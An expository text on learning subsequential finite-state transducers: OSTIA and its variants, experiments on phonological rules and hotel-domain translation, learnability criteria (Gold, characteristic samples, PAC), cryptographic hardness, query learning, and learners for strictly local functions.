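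The pair ddn, ddn prevents this because it shows that the t in dt depends on the word ending there. Either ddt or ddd, paired with its correct output, would also have prevented it. A characteristic sample, which the next section defines, contains enough pairs to prevent every mistake of this kind.

Real data can have the same gap. In *Learning Bias and Phonological-Rule Induction*, Gildea and Jurafsky trained a modified OSTIA on final devoicing. Its arrows could refer back to earlier input letters, so one state could hold any voiced stop (b, d or g). They took pronunciations from a large German dictionary and restored the voiced consonants shown in the spelling. From 20,000 words, the algorithm learned a two-state machine that made no mistakes on 50,000 test words. But this machine returns to its start state after a second voiced stop in a row, so it would not devoice the end of a word that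 ends in two voiced stops. No word in the dictionary ends that way, so the test could not detect the error.

### Large machines from small samples

Early tests of OSTIA used conversions with exact rules. *Experiments Using OSTIA for a Language Production Task* (Angluin and Becerra-Bonache, 2009) reports that Oncina applied it in 1991 to turning Roman numerals into decimal numbers and English number words into Spanish ones. The second task sometimes requires the transducer to delay its output. *Twenty* is *veinte* but *twenty-one* is *veintiuno*, so a machine that writes whole words can't write either one until it knows whether another word follows *twenty*.

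A subsequential transducer can also do integer division by seven, because long division works from left to right and carries only a remainder from one digit to the next. If the remainder is 3 and the next digit is 5, the machine divides 35 by 7, writes 5 and moves to remainder 0. If the quotient keeps its leading zeros, seven states are enough, one for each remainder, with ten arrows each. OSTIA never adds an arrow that was not in its tree, so the sample has to use all seventy arrows before the learned machine can divide every number.

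Gildea and Jurafsky measured what happens on a larger scale when a sample lacks some of what OSTIA needs. They chose flapping, the American English rule that turns the t in *batter* into a quick tap of the tongue. It applies after a stressed vowel, with or without an r in between, and before an unstressed vowel. They took pronunciations from a dictionary, applied the rule by program, and tested the learned machines on 49,280 words. The smallest correct machine has three states. They also tried a version of OSTIA that first aligns each output sound with an input sound, and its machines had three states at every sample size:

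| Training words | States in plain OSTIA's machine | Words wrong, plain OSTIA | Words wrong, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 19 | 2.32% | 0.34% |
| 12,500 | 257 | 16.40% | 0.14% |
| 25,000 | 141 | 4.46% | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | 192 | 3.14% | 0.01% |

Plain OSTIA did best when trained on the fewest words, and even with 50,000 words it did not come close to three states. One of its machines correctly flapped a t after a stressed vowel, but also flapped a t after any sequence of six consonants. More English words would not have corrected this error, because no English word has a t in that position.

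Much of the trouble comes from making the tree onward. In a small sample, a few letters are often enough to identify a word, and the tree then writes the rest of its output at once. Gildea and Jurafsky show this with *bat*, *batter* and *band*. All three outputs begin with the sounds of *ba*, so the machine writes both sounds when it reads b and nothing when it reads the vowel. The finished machine adds this vowel after every b and deletes it wherever it occurs in the input. Misplaced outputs also block correct merges, so the machine stays large, fewer examples pass through each state, and wrong merges become more likely.

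Angluin and Becerra-Bonache saw the same effect with words. They gave OSTIA pairs, each made of a sequence of symbols for a meaning, such as "circle, red, to the right of, triangle", and the matching phrase in a natural language. After ten Spanish pairs, OSTIA's transducer translated "circle, blue" as *el circulo a la izquierda del circulo verde azul*, roughly "the circle to the left of the green circle blue". Its arrow for "circle" output a whole phrase from one of the examples.

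The aligned version avoids this by never writing an output sound before the input sound it matches. The resulting transducer need not be onward. The method also assumes that outputs resemble inputs, which is safe for pronunciation rules but not for functions in general. If the alignment places a sound later than the true machine writes it, merging can't move it earlier. Gildea and Jurafsky point out that the learning guarantee therefore requires alignments that never place a sound too late.

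Some of the errors that remained after alignment involved vowels that had never occurred after a particular state, because OSTIA treats two vowels as no more alike than a vowel and a consonant. When the current state has no arrow for the next letter, the machine produces no output for the whole word. Gildea and Jurafsky used phonetic features, such as whether a sound is a stressed vowel, to fill in the missing arrows.

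### Running time

Gildea and Jurafsky give the worst-case running time as

O(n³(m + k) + nmk)

where n is the total length of all the inputs, m the length of the longest output and k the number of letters in the alphabet. The n³ is easy to account for. The tree can have about n states, so there are about n² pairs to try, and each attempt can set off a chain of up to n further merges. If the cubic term dominates, doubling the sample multiplies the time by eight.

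In practice, the running time usually grows more slowly than this, but still quickly. On a 1990s workstation, Gildea and Jurafsky's modified version took 5 seconds to merge states for 10,000 German words and 4 minutes 44 seconds for 50,000. Five times as many words therefore took about 57 times as long, compared with 125 times under purely cubic growth.

Running time is still a problem for modern data sets, even on modern computers. Ginn and colleagues wrote a highly optimized implementation and still estimated that some runs would take nearly 100 days, so they stopped merging after one day and used the transducer they had by then. A transducer from an interrupted run still reproduces its examples, but many of its states are left over from the tree and have arrows only for continuations in the sample.

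### A different order of merges

Plain OSTIA first tries to merge each state with START, regardless of how similar the two are. A state with little data often ends up merged with START because few examples could contradict the merge. Ginn and colleagues think this is one reason OSTIA generalizes poorly, since it can merge two quite different states.

DD-OSTIA, the data-driven version that Oncina published in 1998, instead uses a measure of how equivalent two states appear to decide which merges to try first. Angluin and Becerra-Bonache compared the two algorithms on their task of putting meanings into words, which has 444 possible inputs. They counted how many randomly chosen pairs each algorithm needed before its machine made no mistakes and stopped changing. These are medians over ten runs for five of their ten languages:

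| Language | Pairs needed by OSTIA | Pairs needed by DD-OSTIA | States in OSTIA's final machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 45 | 40 | 1 |
| Turkish | 185 | 50 | 4 |
| English | 200 | 85 | 2 |
| Greek | 375 | 350 | 9 |
| Hindi | 380 | 175 | 7 |

DD-OSTIA needed fewer pairs than OSTIA in all ten languages, sometimes less than half as many. It still needed 350 of the 444 possible inputs for Greek, which is close to memorizing the whole task. Learning a larger machine does not always take more data. OSTIA needed more pairs for English than for Turkish, although its English machine was smaller.

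DD-OSTIA's advantage is less clear on real data. Ginn and colleagues tested both algorithms on held-out words. DD-OSTIA was more accurate on 13 of 15 data sets for spelling-to-sound conversion, but OSTIA was more accurate on 11 of 22 for word inflection (with three ties) and on all seven for old spellings. These results are weak evidence against Oncina's idea, because Ginn and colleagues' version of DD-OSTIA leaves out the slow-to-compute equivalence measure, and six of its seven runs on old spellings hit the one-day limit.

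Even among simple orders, none is always best. Gildea and Jurafsky compared the standard order with one that takes states in the order in which the examples create them. On German devoicing with 20,000 words, the standard order produced a two-state transducer that made no errors on the test words, while the other order produced one with 12 states and an error rate of about 0.3%. On the English rules, though, the standard order did worse. It also worked better when they grouped similar sounds together in the alphabet than when they arranged the alphabet randomly.

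A better merge order can't make up for a missing example. In our run without ddn, OSTIA would have to merge DD with D to reach the correct machine, but that merge fails whenever OSTIA tries it, because DD has an empty final output and D has t. Pushing the t on the arrow into DD back past DD would remove the clash, but OSTIA does this only when that arrow has to combine with another arrow for d. The only other arrow for d leaves START, so the two would combine only if D merged with START, which it can't.

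### Inputs that have no output

The final-d rule is a total function, meaning it has an output for every input, but many useful functions are partial. A translation function, for instance, has no output for a sequence of words that is not a sentence. OSTIA's guarantee does not extend to partial functions, because a list of correct input-output pairs cannot show that an input has no output.

Suppose a function copies any word over d, n and t but has no output for words that contain nt. The correct machine needs a separate state, N, after reading n, with no arrow for t. OSTIA merges N into START because both have an empty final output and no example pair conflicts with the merge. The learned machine therefore copies every word, including those that contain nt. More pairs won't change this, because none of them can contain nt.

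Three variants use additional information to prevent such merges:

- OSTIA-N also takes a list of inputs that have no output, and it rejects any merge that would give one of them an output. Here nt alone is enough to keep N and START apart.
- OSTIA-D takes a finite automaton for the domain, the set of inputs that have an output. It allows two states to merge only if their prefixes lead to the same state of that automaton.
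- OSTIA-R does the same with an automaton for the range, the set of possible outputs.

OSTIA-DR combines the last two variants and is the version with word-order limits in the earlier comparison with recurrent networks. The user must supply the automata, but simple ones that record which words may follow each other are easy to estimate from the training sentences.

This kind of knowledge would not have helped in the run without ddn. Every word over d, n and t is a legal input to the final-d rule. The wrong output, dtn, is also legal, because it is the correct output for the input dtn. OSTIA-D and OSTIA-R can exclude illegal inputs and outputs, but they can't detect when the machine pairs a legal input with the wrong legal output.

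### Translation systems of the 1990s

The most ambitious early use of OSTIA was translation in narrow domains. The EU-funded EuTrans project worked on conversations between a traveler and a hotel receptionist about rooms, keys, wake-up calls and bills. Amengual, Benedí and colleagues describe its text system in *Error Correcting Parsing for Text-to-text Machine Translation using Finite State Models*. A program generated half a million pairs of Spanish sentences and English translations, of which about 171,000 were distinct. The Spanish sentences used fewer than 700 different words.

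After training on 490,000 pairs, the transducer had an error rate of 0.74% on new sentences from the same generator, measured as the share of words that would have to be changed to correct its English output. But when the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced 1% of the input words, the error rate rose to 13%, and when they altered 10%, it rose to 75%. A deterministic machine can't continue if its current state has no arrow for the next word, and one wrong word can send it to the wrong state for the rest of the sentence.

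Amengual and colleagues therefore added a step that finds the most probable sentence the transducer can read, given the typical errors in the input, and translates that sentence instead. This reduced the error rate at 10% distortion to 3.5%. It also lowered the rate on clean input from 0.74% to 0.18%, because it compensated for gaps in the learned transducer.

The system did worse on sentences that users wrote themselves. Of 166 such sentences, it translated 41% correctly, 31% approximately and 28% wrongly. When one user asked for the bill, the system matched the request to the nearest sentence it could translate, a complaint about the bill.

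Word order was another difficulty. When Spanish and English order their words differently, the transducer has to hold words in its state, and each combination of held words needs its own state. In *Learning extended finite state models for language translation*, Vilar, Vidal and Amengual automatically reordered the output sentences before training so that they followed the input more closely. OSTIA then needed fewer examples and learned smaller transducers.

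## What the learning guarantee promises and what it does not

OSTIA recovered the final-d rule exactly from eight pairs, but it returned a wrong machine when we removed ddn. Both results are consistent with its guarantee. Every total subsequential function has a finite set of examples from which OSTIA recovers it, but the guarantee applies only when the data contain such a set. Two criteria make this precise, one about what a learner does eventually and another that limits the time and data it may use.

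### Identification in the limit

Gold introduced the first criterion in 1967. A learner receives an endless series of examples and gives a hypothesis after each one. It identifies a class of functions in the limit if, for every function in the class, its hypotheses are all correct from some point on. It must succeed for every order of the examples in which each input eventually appears. Papazov and Flammarion explain in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) that if one helpful order were enough, the first example could encode the target machine, and the learner would only have to decode it.

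A crude learner can meet this criterion. *Nondeterministic functional transducer inference algorithm* (Mendoza-Drosik, 2020) describes one that tries all machines from smallest to largest and returns the first that fits the examples so far. If size includes the letters on the arrows, only finitely many machines are smaller than the target. Any smaller machine that computes a different function gives a wrong output, or none, for some input. When that input eventually appears with its correct output, the learner permanently rules out the machine. The argument also works for nondeterministic machines that compute total functions.

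This learner is impractical even for small machines. The final-d machine has only two states and writes at most two letters at a time, but about 52 billion machines fit that description. The criterion also does little to distinguish subsequential functions from other classes. Papazov and Flammarion show that the functions computable in polynomial time, a far larger class, are identifiable too, although Gold proved that no algorithm identifies all total computable functions from their inputs and outputs.

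### Polynomial time and data

The second criterion goes back to a 1978 paper by Gold, and de la Higuera, in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, returned to it in 1997. A class of functions is identifiable in polynomial time and data if some learner meets two conditions, where the size of a sample is the total number of letters in it:

1. There is a polynomial p such that the learner returns a hypothesis from any sample of size m within p(m) steps.
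2. There is a polynomial q such that every target machine of size k has a characteristic sample of size at most q(k).

A characteristic sample is a finite set of examples such that the learner returns the correct function whenever its data are correct and include the set. OSTIA meets both conditions for total subsequential functions.

The eight pairs are a characteristic sample for OSTIA and the final-d rule. Their inputs total 12 letters and so do their outputs, so the sample's size is 24. Adding more correct pairs cannot make OSTIA learn the wrong rule. The outputs for d and dn have no common beginning, and those for dd and ddn share only a d, so the tree writes exactly what the rule determines and never writes a letter too early. OSTIA cannot merge D or DD into START, because their final outputs differ from START's in any data that contain the eight pairs. All the other merges it makes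 join states with the same tails, and correct data are always consistent with such a merge.

Examples for other targets must meet the same requirements. For each arrow of the canonical transducer, some words must use the arrow and determine exactly what it writes. For any two states that OSTIA might confuse, the examples must include a continuation on which their tails differ. A machine with n states and k letters has at most nk arrows, so the number of words needed grows only polynomially.

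### One sample, two learners

A sample that is sufficient for OSTIA may not be sufficient for another learner. The learner from the first section, which assumes that only the last letter matters, has sixteen blanks to fill. It starts with more information about the final-d rule than OSTIA does, but the eight pairs are not enough for it. No letter follows n or t in any of the pairs, so six of its blanks stay empty. OSTIA makes up for the same missing data by merging N and T into START.

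That is a guess, and it would be wrong if the target were, for example, a rule that changes a final d to t except after an n, so that nd stays nd. A subsequential transducer with three states computes this rule, which agrees with the final-d rule on all eight pairs. OSTIA would therefore still return the final-d rule from these pairs, and it would stay wrong at least until the data included a word ending in nd.

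For any two functions in the class, at least one of their characteristic samples must contain an input on which they differ. Otherwise the two samples combined would be correct data for both functions, and the learner would have to return two different answers for the same data. This explains why some classes fail the criterion. De la Higuera proved that nondeterministic finite automata and context-free grammars both do. Suppose a nondeterministic automaton reads words over the single letter a, and on the first letter it can enter any of ten loops, whose lengths are the primes from 2 to 29. Each loop accepts a word unless the word's length is a multiple of the loop's length. This automaton has 130 states, and the shortest nonempty word it rejects has 6,469,693,230 letters.

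If a sample contains only nonempty words shorter than the first one the large automaton rejects, it could also have come from a tiny automaton that accepts every nonempty word. As we add primes, the length of that first rejected word grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. The tiny automaton has one fixed sample, which can't contain all these rejected words, so the samples for the large automata must contain the rest. Deterministic automata avoid this problem because if two of them, with n and m states, differ, they differ on some word shorter than n + m letters.

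### Why correct pairs can be enough

OSTIA learns only from correct pairs, without examples of wrong ones. For languages, this kind of data is often too weak. Gold proved that no learner can identify all regular languages from positive examples, which are words that belong to the language. Suppose that a learner could. We show it the word d repeatedly until it settles on the language that contains only d. Then we add dd and repeat both words until it settles on the language that contains only those two, then add ddd, and so on. Every nonempty word over d eventually appears, so the data are a complete presentation of an infinite regular language, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never identifies that language.

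This argument does not apply to a total function, because each input has exactly one output. The pair (d, t) rules out every other output for d, so it also serves as a negative example for infinitely many wrong pairs. Any wrong hypothesis fails on some input, and the correct pair for that input will contradict it.

This advantage does not extend to partial functions. For any regular language, there is a subsequential function that copies the words in the language and has no output for other words. A list of its input-output pairs contains the same information as a list of words in the language. If a learner could identify all partial subsequential functions from pairs, it could identify all regular languages from positive examples, which is impossible. Any learner therefore needs some information about the domain, and OSTIA's order of merges did not cause its failure to learn that words containing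 nt have no output.

Mendoza-Drosik suggests making a partial function total by assigning the output # to every input without one. This works for nondeterministic machines, but it can make a subsequential function non-subsequential. In the example with nt, the inputs d^k n and d^k nt are at distance 1, but their new outputs, d^k n and #, are at distance k + 2. This distance grows without limit as k increases, so by Choffrut's theorem the new function is not subsequential.

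Rational relations are no easier to learn, because an input may have several outputs, so the pair (d, t) no longer rules out (d, d). For any regular language, some rational relation pairs the single input d with every word in the language, so Gold's argument applies again. Nondeterminism alone does not prevent learning. Mendoza-Drosik gives a merging algorithm for nondeterministic machines that compute total functions and meet an extra condition on how their paths may overlap. But the proof assumes that the sample includes every input whose length is at most twice the number of states in the target. For ten states and a three-letter alphabet, that is about 5.2 billion inputs.

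### With less than a characteristic sample

If the data lack a characteristic sample, the guarantee puts no limit on OSTIA's error rate. More data can even make the result worse, as in Gildea and Jurafsky's flapping experiment.

OSTIA also can't determine whether its data are sufficient. The same eight pairs are sufficient if the target is the final-d rule but insufficient if it is the rival with the exception after n. A user who knew a limit on the number of states could in principle list enough inputs to be sure, but, as we saw, such a list grows exponentially.

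The guarantee also requires every pair to be correct. Suppose someone mistakenly adds a ninth pair in which nd stays nd. N can no longer merge with START, because one would write d where the other writes t, and it can't merge with D either. The finished machine has three states, and N's only outgoing arrow is for d. The machine gets nd wrong and has no output for nn or nt. More correct pairs could supply the missing arrows, but the error on nd would remain, because OSTIA's machine always reproduces every pair in its sample.

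Finally, ordinary data may never contain the examples a learner needs. Chandlee and colleagues tested a related learner on artificial words because its characteristic sample includes every short sequence of sounds, and real languages forbid some of them. Random words can also lack the needed examples. For example, one function copies every word, except that it changes a final d to t if the word begins with a particular sequence of twenty letters ending in n. A 23-state machine computes this function, which has a small characteristic sample. But with a three-letter alphabet, only about one random word in 3.5 billion begins with that sequence. Given a million long random words, OSTIA would almost certainly learn to copy everything.

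### Being approximately right on random data

The machine that copies everything is a success if judged by its error rate on new random words, because it would almost never make a mistake on them. Valiant's 1984 criterion of probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, judges learners by their error rate on new examples. Training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may be any distribution. For any error rate ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis whose error rate on new examples is at most ε. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), note that a learner may ignore very rare examples, since they add almost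 nothing to its error.

The amount of data is not the main difficulty here. An automaton with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are N candidate automata, the probability that any of the bad ones fits is at most N(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are at most 100^200 · 2^100 automata with 100 states and two letters. If ε and δ are both 1%, about 99,500 examples are enough. With 99% probability, every automaton of this size that fits them all is right on at least 99% of new examples. The guarantee does not include a method for finding such an automaton.

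Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine that fits a given sample is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method would also solve many problems that have no known polynomial-time solution. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, which write output as they read, although researchers usually cite it for automata that only accept or reject. They found problems in published adaptations of the proof and gave a correct one for automata with a two-letter alphabet. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) show in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the problem stays NP-hard even if the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string, which amounts to watching a single run of a machine.

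OSTIA runs in polynomial time because it does not solve this problem. It returns the smallest machine for the target when the sample is characteristic, but otherwise it may return one that is far too large, as it did for flapping.

### Learning as codebreaking

NP-hardness does not rule out learners that return something other than a small automaton. Kearns and Valiant mention a class of logical formulas that is NP-hard to learn if the hypothesis must have the same form as the target, but easy to learn if it may have another form. A neural network might similarly predict what an automaton does without containing anything like a table of states. But Kearns and Valiant used a link between learning and cryptography to show that allowing other forms of hypothesis does not make automata easy to learn.

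Their argument also covers transducers, because we can turn any deterministic automaton into one. The transducer has the same states and arrows but writes nothing as it reads. Its final output is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. It computes a total subsequential function, and predicting its output is the same task as predicting whether the automaton accepts.

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it efficiently. Suppose Eve wants to read other people's messages. She can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted text, paired with its original message, is a training example for the decryption function. If an efficient learner could learn that function from random examples, Eve could use the learner to break the code.

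The remaining step is to make decryption simple enough for a finite automaton. Kearns and Valiant add some precomputed powers of the encrypted number to each example. Anyone can calculate these powers, so including them doesn't weaken the encryption, but they allow a fairly small logical formula that contains the key to compute a bit of the message. Pitt and Warmuth had already shown that if such formulas are hard to learn, so are automata. An efficient PAC learner for automata of polynomial size could therefore break RSA. This is true even if the learner can output any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

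Kearns and Valiant's examples follow a special distribution, but *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for automata that read uniformly random strings of bits, under a different cryptographic assumption. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, show that richer feedback does not help in general. Their learner sees accepted words and is told, after every prefix, whether the prefix is itself a word of the language and which symbols could come next. A language model's output gives similar information when it allows some next symbols and excludes others.

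The proof starts from an automaton that is hard to learn and reads words of N bits. A new automaton reads one more bit and accepts if the old one accepts the first N bits or if the last bit is 1. The training data contains only words that end in 1. Before the Nth bit, either symbol can always come next and the prefix is never a complete word, so the extra labels are the same in every example. After the Nth bit, a 0 can come next exactly when the old automaton accepts. The rich labels therefore contain no more information than the original yes-or-no label. Bhattamishra and colleagues claimed in 2023 that efficient learning was possible in this setting, but withdrew the claim when they found this proof. They note that the result applies to neural models trained on such labels.

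These theorems show that no efficient learner succeeds on all automata. Their proofs use automata that carry out part of a decryption, so they don't show that the final-d rule is hard for a network. The theorems are also consistent with OSTIA's guarantee. Even these automata have small characteristic samples, but Eve can't assemble one efficiently without the key. If she could, she could break the code by running OSTIA on the sample.

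Random data can be sufficient if the right examples are likely to appear in them. Papazov and Flammarion report that Parekh and Honavar proved in 2001 that finite-state transducers are PAC-learnable under simple distributions. The central simple distribution gives a word a probability of roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If the examples in a characteristic sample all have short descriptions, a random sample will probably include them. In the earlier example with a special opening sequence, twenty n's in a row would be fairly common under this distribution. Twenty letters without any pattern take about 32 bits to describe, so they would be about as rare as before. No program can calculate K for every word, so it is hard to check whether real data follow such a distribution.

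### Learners that ask questions

A learner that can ask for examples does not have to wait for the right ones. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a particular word belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a word on which it fails. *Query learning of subsequential transducers* (Vilar, 1996) adapts this method to transducers by replacing the first question with a translation query, which asks for the output for a chosen input. It keeps the second question, known as an equivalence query.

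On the final-d rule, a learner of this type first asks for the outputs of the empty word, d, n and t. Nothing yet suggests that it needs more than one state, so it proposes a machine that always turns d into t. The teacher answers that this fails on dn. The learner now compares prefixes by what happens after them if the word ends, if n follows and if dn follows. For each prefix, it removes whatever the three outputs have in common at the beginning:

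| Prefix | Common beginning | Left if the word ends | Left if n follows | Left if dn follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty | n | dn |
| d | empty | t | dn | ddn |
| n | n | empty | n | dn |
| t | t | empty | n | dn |
| dd | d | t | dn | ddn |
| dn | dn | empty | n | dn |
| dt | dt | empty | n | dn |

The last three columns show a small part of each prefix's tails. The row for d differs from the row for the empty prefix, so the learner gives d its own state and adds rows for dd, dn and dt. Each new row matches the row for one of the two states, which determines where the corresponding arrow leads, and the common beginnings determine the arrows' outputs. The result is the canonical transducer, which the teacher accepts. The run takes 17 different translation queries and two equivalence queries.

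L* needs at most one equivalence query per state of the smallest automaton and a polynomial number of questions about single words. *Active Learning of Sequential Transducers with Side Information about the Domain* (Berthon, Boiret and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantees for transducers as comparable. The paper calls this kind of query learner OSTIA, although it does not merge states in a tree of given examples. The running time also depends on the teacher, because it grows with the length of the longest counterexample, as Colcombet and colleagues note for L*.

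Few real teachers can answer equivalence queries, so Vilar also studied a version that replaces them with random examples. If a proposed machine is right on enough of these, it is probably approximately correct. A learner that can also make translation queries can do what Kearns and Valiant showed to be infeasible from random examples alone, if the codes are secure. Translation queries make the difference because they would let Eve choose any text and have the owner of the key decrypt it.

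Some codes remain secure even against an attacker who can have chosen messages decrypted. Angluin and Kharitonov use such a code in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* to show that queries do not make richer classes efficiently learnable. These classes include two-way automata and finite unions or intersections of ordinary automata, which can describe some regular languages with far fewer states than a single ordinary automaton.

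Knowledge about the domain can reduce the number of equivalence queries. Berthon and colleagues give the learner an automaton for a set of words that includes every input for which the target has an output. The learner asks for translations only within this set, and its machine may do anything outside it. For example, the target might copy the words of a complicated language and have no output for other words. The canonical transducer then needs about as many states as an automaton for that language. If the learner already knows the language, a one-state machine is enough, and the learner needs only one equivalence query.

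In general, the number of equivalence queries is at most the number of states in the smallest machine that is correct on the known set. The learner looks for the smallest machines that fit its incomplete table. If two different ones fit, it queries the translation of a word on which they differ, and it proposes a machine only when one remains. This saves equivalence queries but requires more computation, because finding a smallest machine that fits incomplete data is the kind of problem that Gold proved NP-hard. Berthon and colleagues express this problem as equations between strings and translate them into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver.

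## Learning faster by assuming more: strictly local functions and known structure

A learner that can't ask questions can still learn from fewer examples if it assumes more about the target. OSTIA has to work out from the data both which prefixes share a state and the output on each arrow. Many useful functions, including most phonological rules, belong to narrower classes of subsequential functions in which the learner can know the states before it sees any data.

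### Functions with a limited view

Chandlee and colleagues call a function input strictly local if there is a number k such that, for all inputs x and y,

if x and y end in the same k − 1 letters, then tails(x) = tails(y)

An input shorter than k − 1 letters counts as its own ending. In effect, the machine's output at each step depends only on a window of k letters, the one it is reading and the k − 1 before it. The final-d rule meets the condition with k = 2, because words that end in d share one set of tails and all other words share another. The learner with sixteen blanks in the first section made this assumption.

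Every such function has a machine with one state for each string of up to k − 1 letters, and each arrow leads to the state named after the last k − 1 letters read. For the letters d, n and t and k = 2, the states are START, D, N and T. All such functions with the same alphabet and k can therefore share one diagram of states and arrows, and differ only in their arrow outputs and final outputs.

Some rules depend instead on what the machine has already written. In Johore Malay, a nasal consonant makes the following vowels and glides nasal until another consonant stops the spread. In *pengawasan* ("supervision"), the *ng* makes *a*, *w* and *a* nasal, and the *s* stops the spread. The rule applies to runs of vowels and glides of any length, so no fixed window on the input is always wide enough to include the nasal consonant. In the output, though, the sound just before each affected one is always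 nasal. *Output Strictly Local Functions* (Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz, 2015) defines a class for such rules by applying the same condition to P(x) and P(y), the outputs already determined after x and y.

The final-d rule is not output strictly local for any k. The machine has written the same string, n, after reading n and after reading nd, but the two inputs have different tails. More generally, a machine whose state depends only on its output can't change state without writing something, so it can't remember a letter it is holding back.

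Some subsequential functions belong to neither class. Chandlee and colleagues give an example over the letters a, b and c that copies its input until the first a and then changes every later b to a. It leaves bcccb unchanged and turns acccb into accca. The prefixes bccc and accc have different tails, although their last three letters agree in both the input and the output. Adding more c's creates the same problem for any larger window. The function that devoices a final d only after an even number of n's is outside both classes for a similar reason.

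### Merging without trial and error

Chandlee and colleagues' Input Strictly Local Function Learning Algorithm (ISLFLA) takes k from the user. Like OSTIA, it builds a prefix tree and makes it onward. OSTIA then tests which merges work, but ISLFLA merges every state with the state named after its last k − 1 letters. If this leaves a state with two arrows for the same letter, ISLFLA pushes output back and merges further, as OSTIA does. If a state ends up with two different final outputs, ISLFLA stops and reports insufficient data.

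Given the seven pairs without ddn, ISLFLA stops instead of returning a wrong answer as OSTIA did. ISLFLA has to merge DD and D because both end in d, but DD has an empty final output and D has t. OSTIA rejected this merge, but ISLFLA can't, because a machine with two separate states for the same ending would not have the required form.

It doesn't detect every gap, however. With ddn restored, the merge succeeds and ISLFLA returns a four-state machine. No example continues after n or t, though, so no arrows leave N or T, and the machine has no output for nd.

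The message can also be misleading. Suppose the target is the even-n function, which changes d to t but leaves nd alone, and the user sets k to 2. Once the sample contains d, dn and nd, ISLFLA has to merge two states with different final outputs, and it reports insufficient data. More data would not help, because the target is not input strictly local with k = 2, as the algorithm requires.

Because ISLFLA never undoes a merge, it makes at most one for each state of the tree. Its running time is

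O(n · m · k · s)

where n is the number of states in the tree, m the length of the longest output and s the number of letters in the alphabet. OSTIA's bound contained n³.

### Twenty-two pairs instead of eight

Chandlee and colleagues prove that ISLFLA returns the right function if its data include two sets of inputs with their outputs:

- All strings of up to k letters.
- All strings of k + 1 letters in which the first k lead to a state with a nonempty final output.

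For the final-d rule, the first set has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 strings. Only D has a nonempty final output, so the second set has the 9 strings formed by adding d, n or t to the end of dd, nd or td. The longer strings keep the tree from writing a t too early. If nd were the only example that began with nd, the arrow from N for d would write t at once, and ND would then clash with D.

The total is 22 pairs, while OSTIA needed only eight. Some of the extra pairs come from the general recipe, since one continuation each of dd, nd and td would have been enough here. The main reason for the difference is that ISLFLA keeps START, N and T separate and needs evidence for the arrows of each. OSTIA merges them because the data don't rule it out, and for this target the merges are correct. The gap widens as the alphabet grows. With forty letters, of which only d changes, the recipe lists 3,241 pairs, but OSTIA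 would need only 82 well-chosen ones.

This doesn't contradict the better bounds, which describe how requirements grow over a whole class, not what one easy target needs. However, only the bound on time supports a firm comparison. Chandlee and colleagues wrote in 2014 that ISLFLA improves on OSTIA in both time and data, but in 2015 they wrote that they knew of no analysis of how much data OSTIA needs.

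The stronger assumption lets the user choose a sufficient sample without knowing the target. The set of all words of up to k + 1 letters includes both sets. For a three-letter alphabet and k = 2, there are forty such words, and ISLFLA will learn any total function of this kind from them. No finite list does the same for OSTIA, because some subsequential function always agrees with the target on the list and differs on a longer word. Strictly local functions are also convenient for testing language models because a sufficient sample can be chosen without knowing the target.

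Both the list and the machine grow quickly with k. For an alphabet of 50 sounds, Markowska and Heinz (2025), in *Learning k-ISL functions with phonological features*, count 53 states for k = 2; 2,553 for k = 3; and 127,553 for k = 4. Each count includes two states for the edges of the word.

### Filling in the blanks of a known machine

If every function in the class has the same states and arrows, the learner doesn't have to build them. *Very efficient learning of structured classes of subsequential functions from positive data* (Jardine, Chandlee and colleagues, 2014) presents SOSFIA (Structured Onward Subsequential Function Inference Algorithm), which receives the states and arrows in advance and fills in only the outputs.

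To find what the arrow from N writes for d, SOSFIA takes the shortest input that leads to N, which is n. It finds the longest beginning shared by the outputs of all sample inputs that start with n, then does the same for inputs that start with nd. The arrow writes whatever the second shared beginning adds to the first. If the sample contains n, nd and ndn with outputs n, nt and ndn, both shared beginnings are n, so the arrow writes nothing. SOSFIA does this once for each arrow, and its running time and the data it needs both grow linearly.

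SOSFIA can also use a diagram that doesn't describe a window on the input. For example, if the states recorded the last letter and whether the number of n's so far is even, SOSFIA could learn the even-n function. A known diagram also solves the problem of partial functions. If a function has no output for words that contain nt, its diagram has no arrow for t leaving N, and SOSFIA never adds one.

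Output strictly local functions don't share a diagram, because an arrow's destination depends on its output. So OSLFIA, the algorithm in the 2015 paper, finds the states as it runs. It starts at the beginning of the word, works out an arrow's output from common beginnings, and names the destination after the last k − 1 letters written. Chandlee and colleagues prove that it needs at most quadratic time and data.

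### Ignoring the letters in between

Neither kind of window can handle rules that act across a distance and leave the sounds in between unchanged. In Turkish, the vowel of the plural ending depends on the last vowel of the noun, so *ev* ("house") becomes *evler* but *kız* ("girl") becomes *kızlar*, no matter which consonants separate the two vowels. Linguists place the relevant sounds on a tier, a copy of the word with all other sounds removed. On a tier that contains only vowels, the two vowels are adjacent, so a window of two is enough.

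The function that changes every b after an a also becomes local this way. If the tier contains only a's, its last letter shows whether an a has occurred. The even-n function is still not local, because no window of fixed width shows whether a long row of n's has even length.

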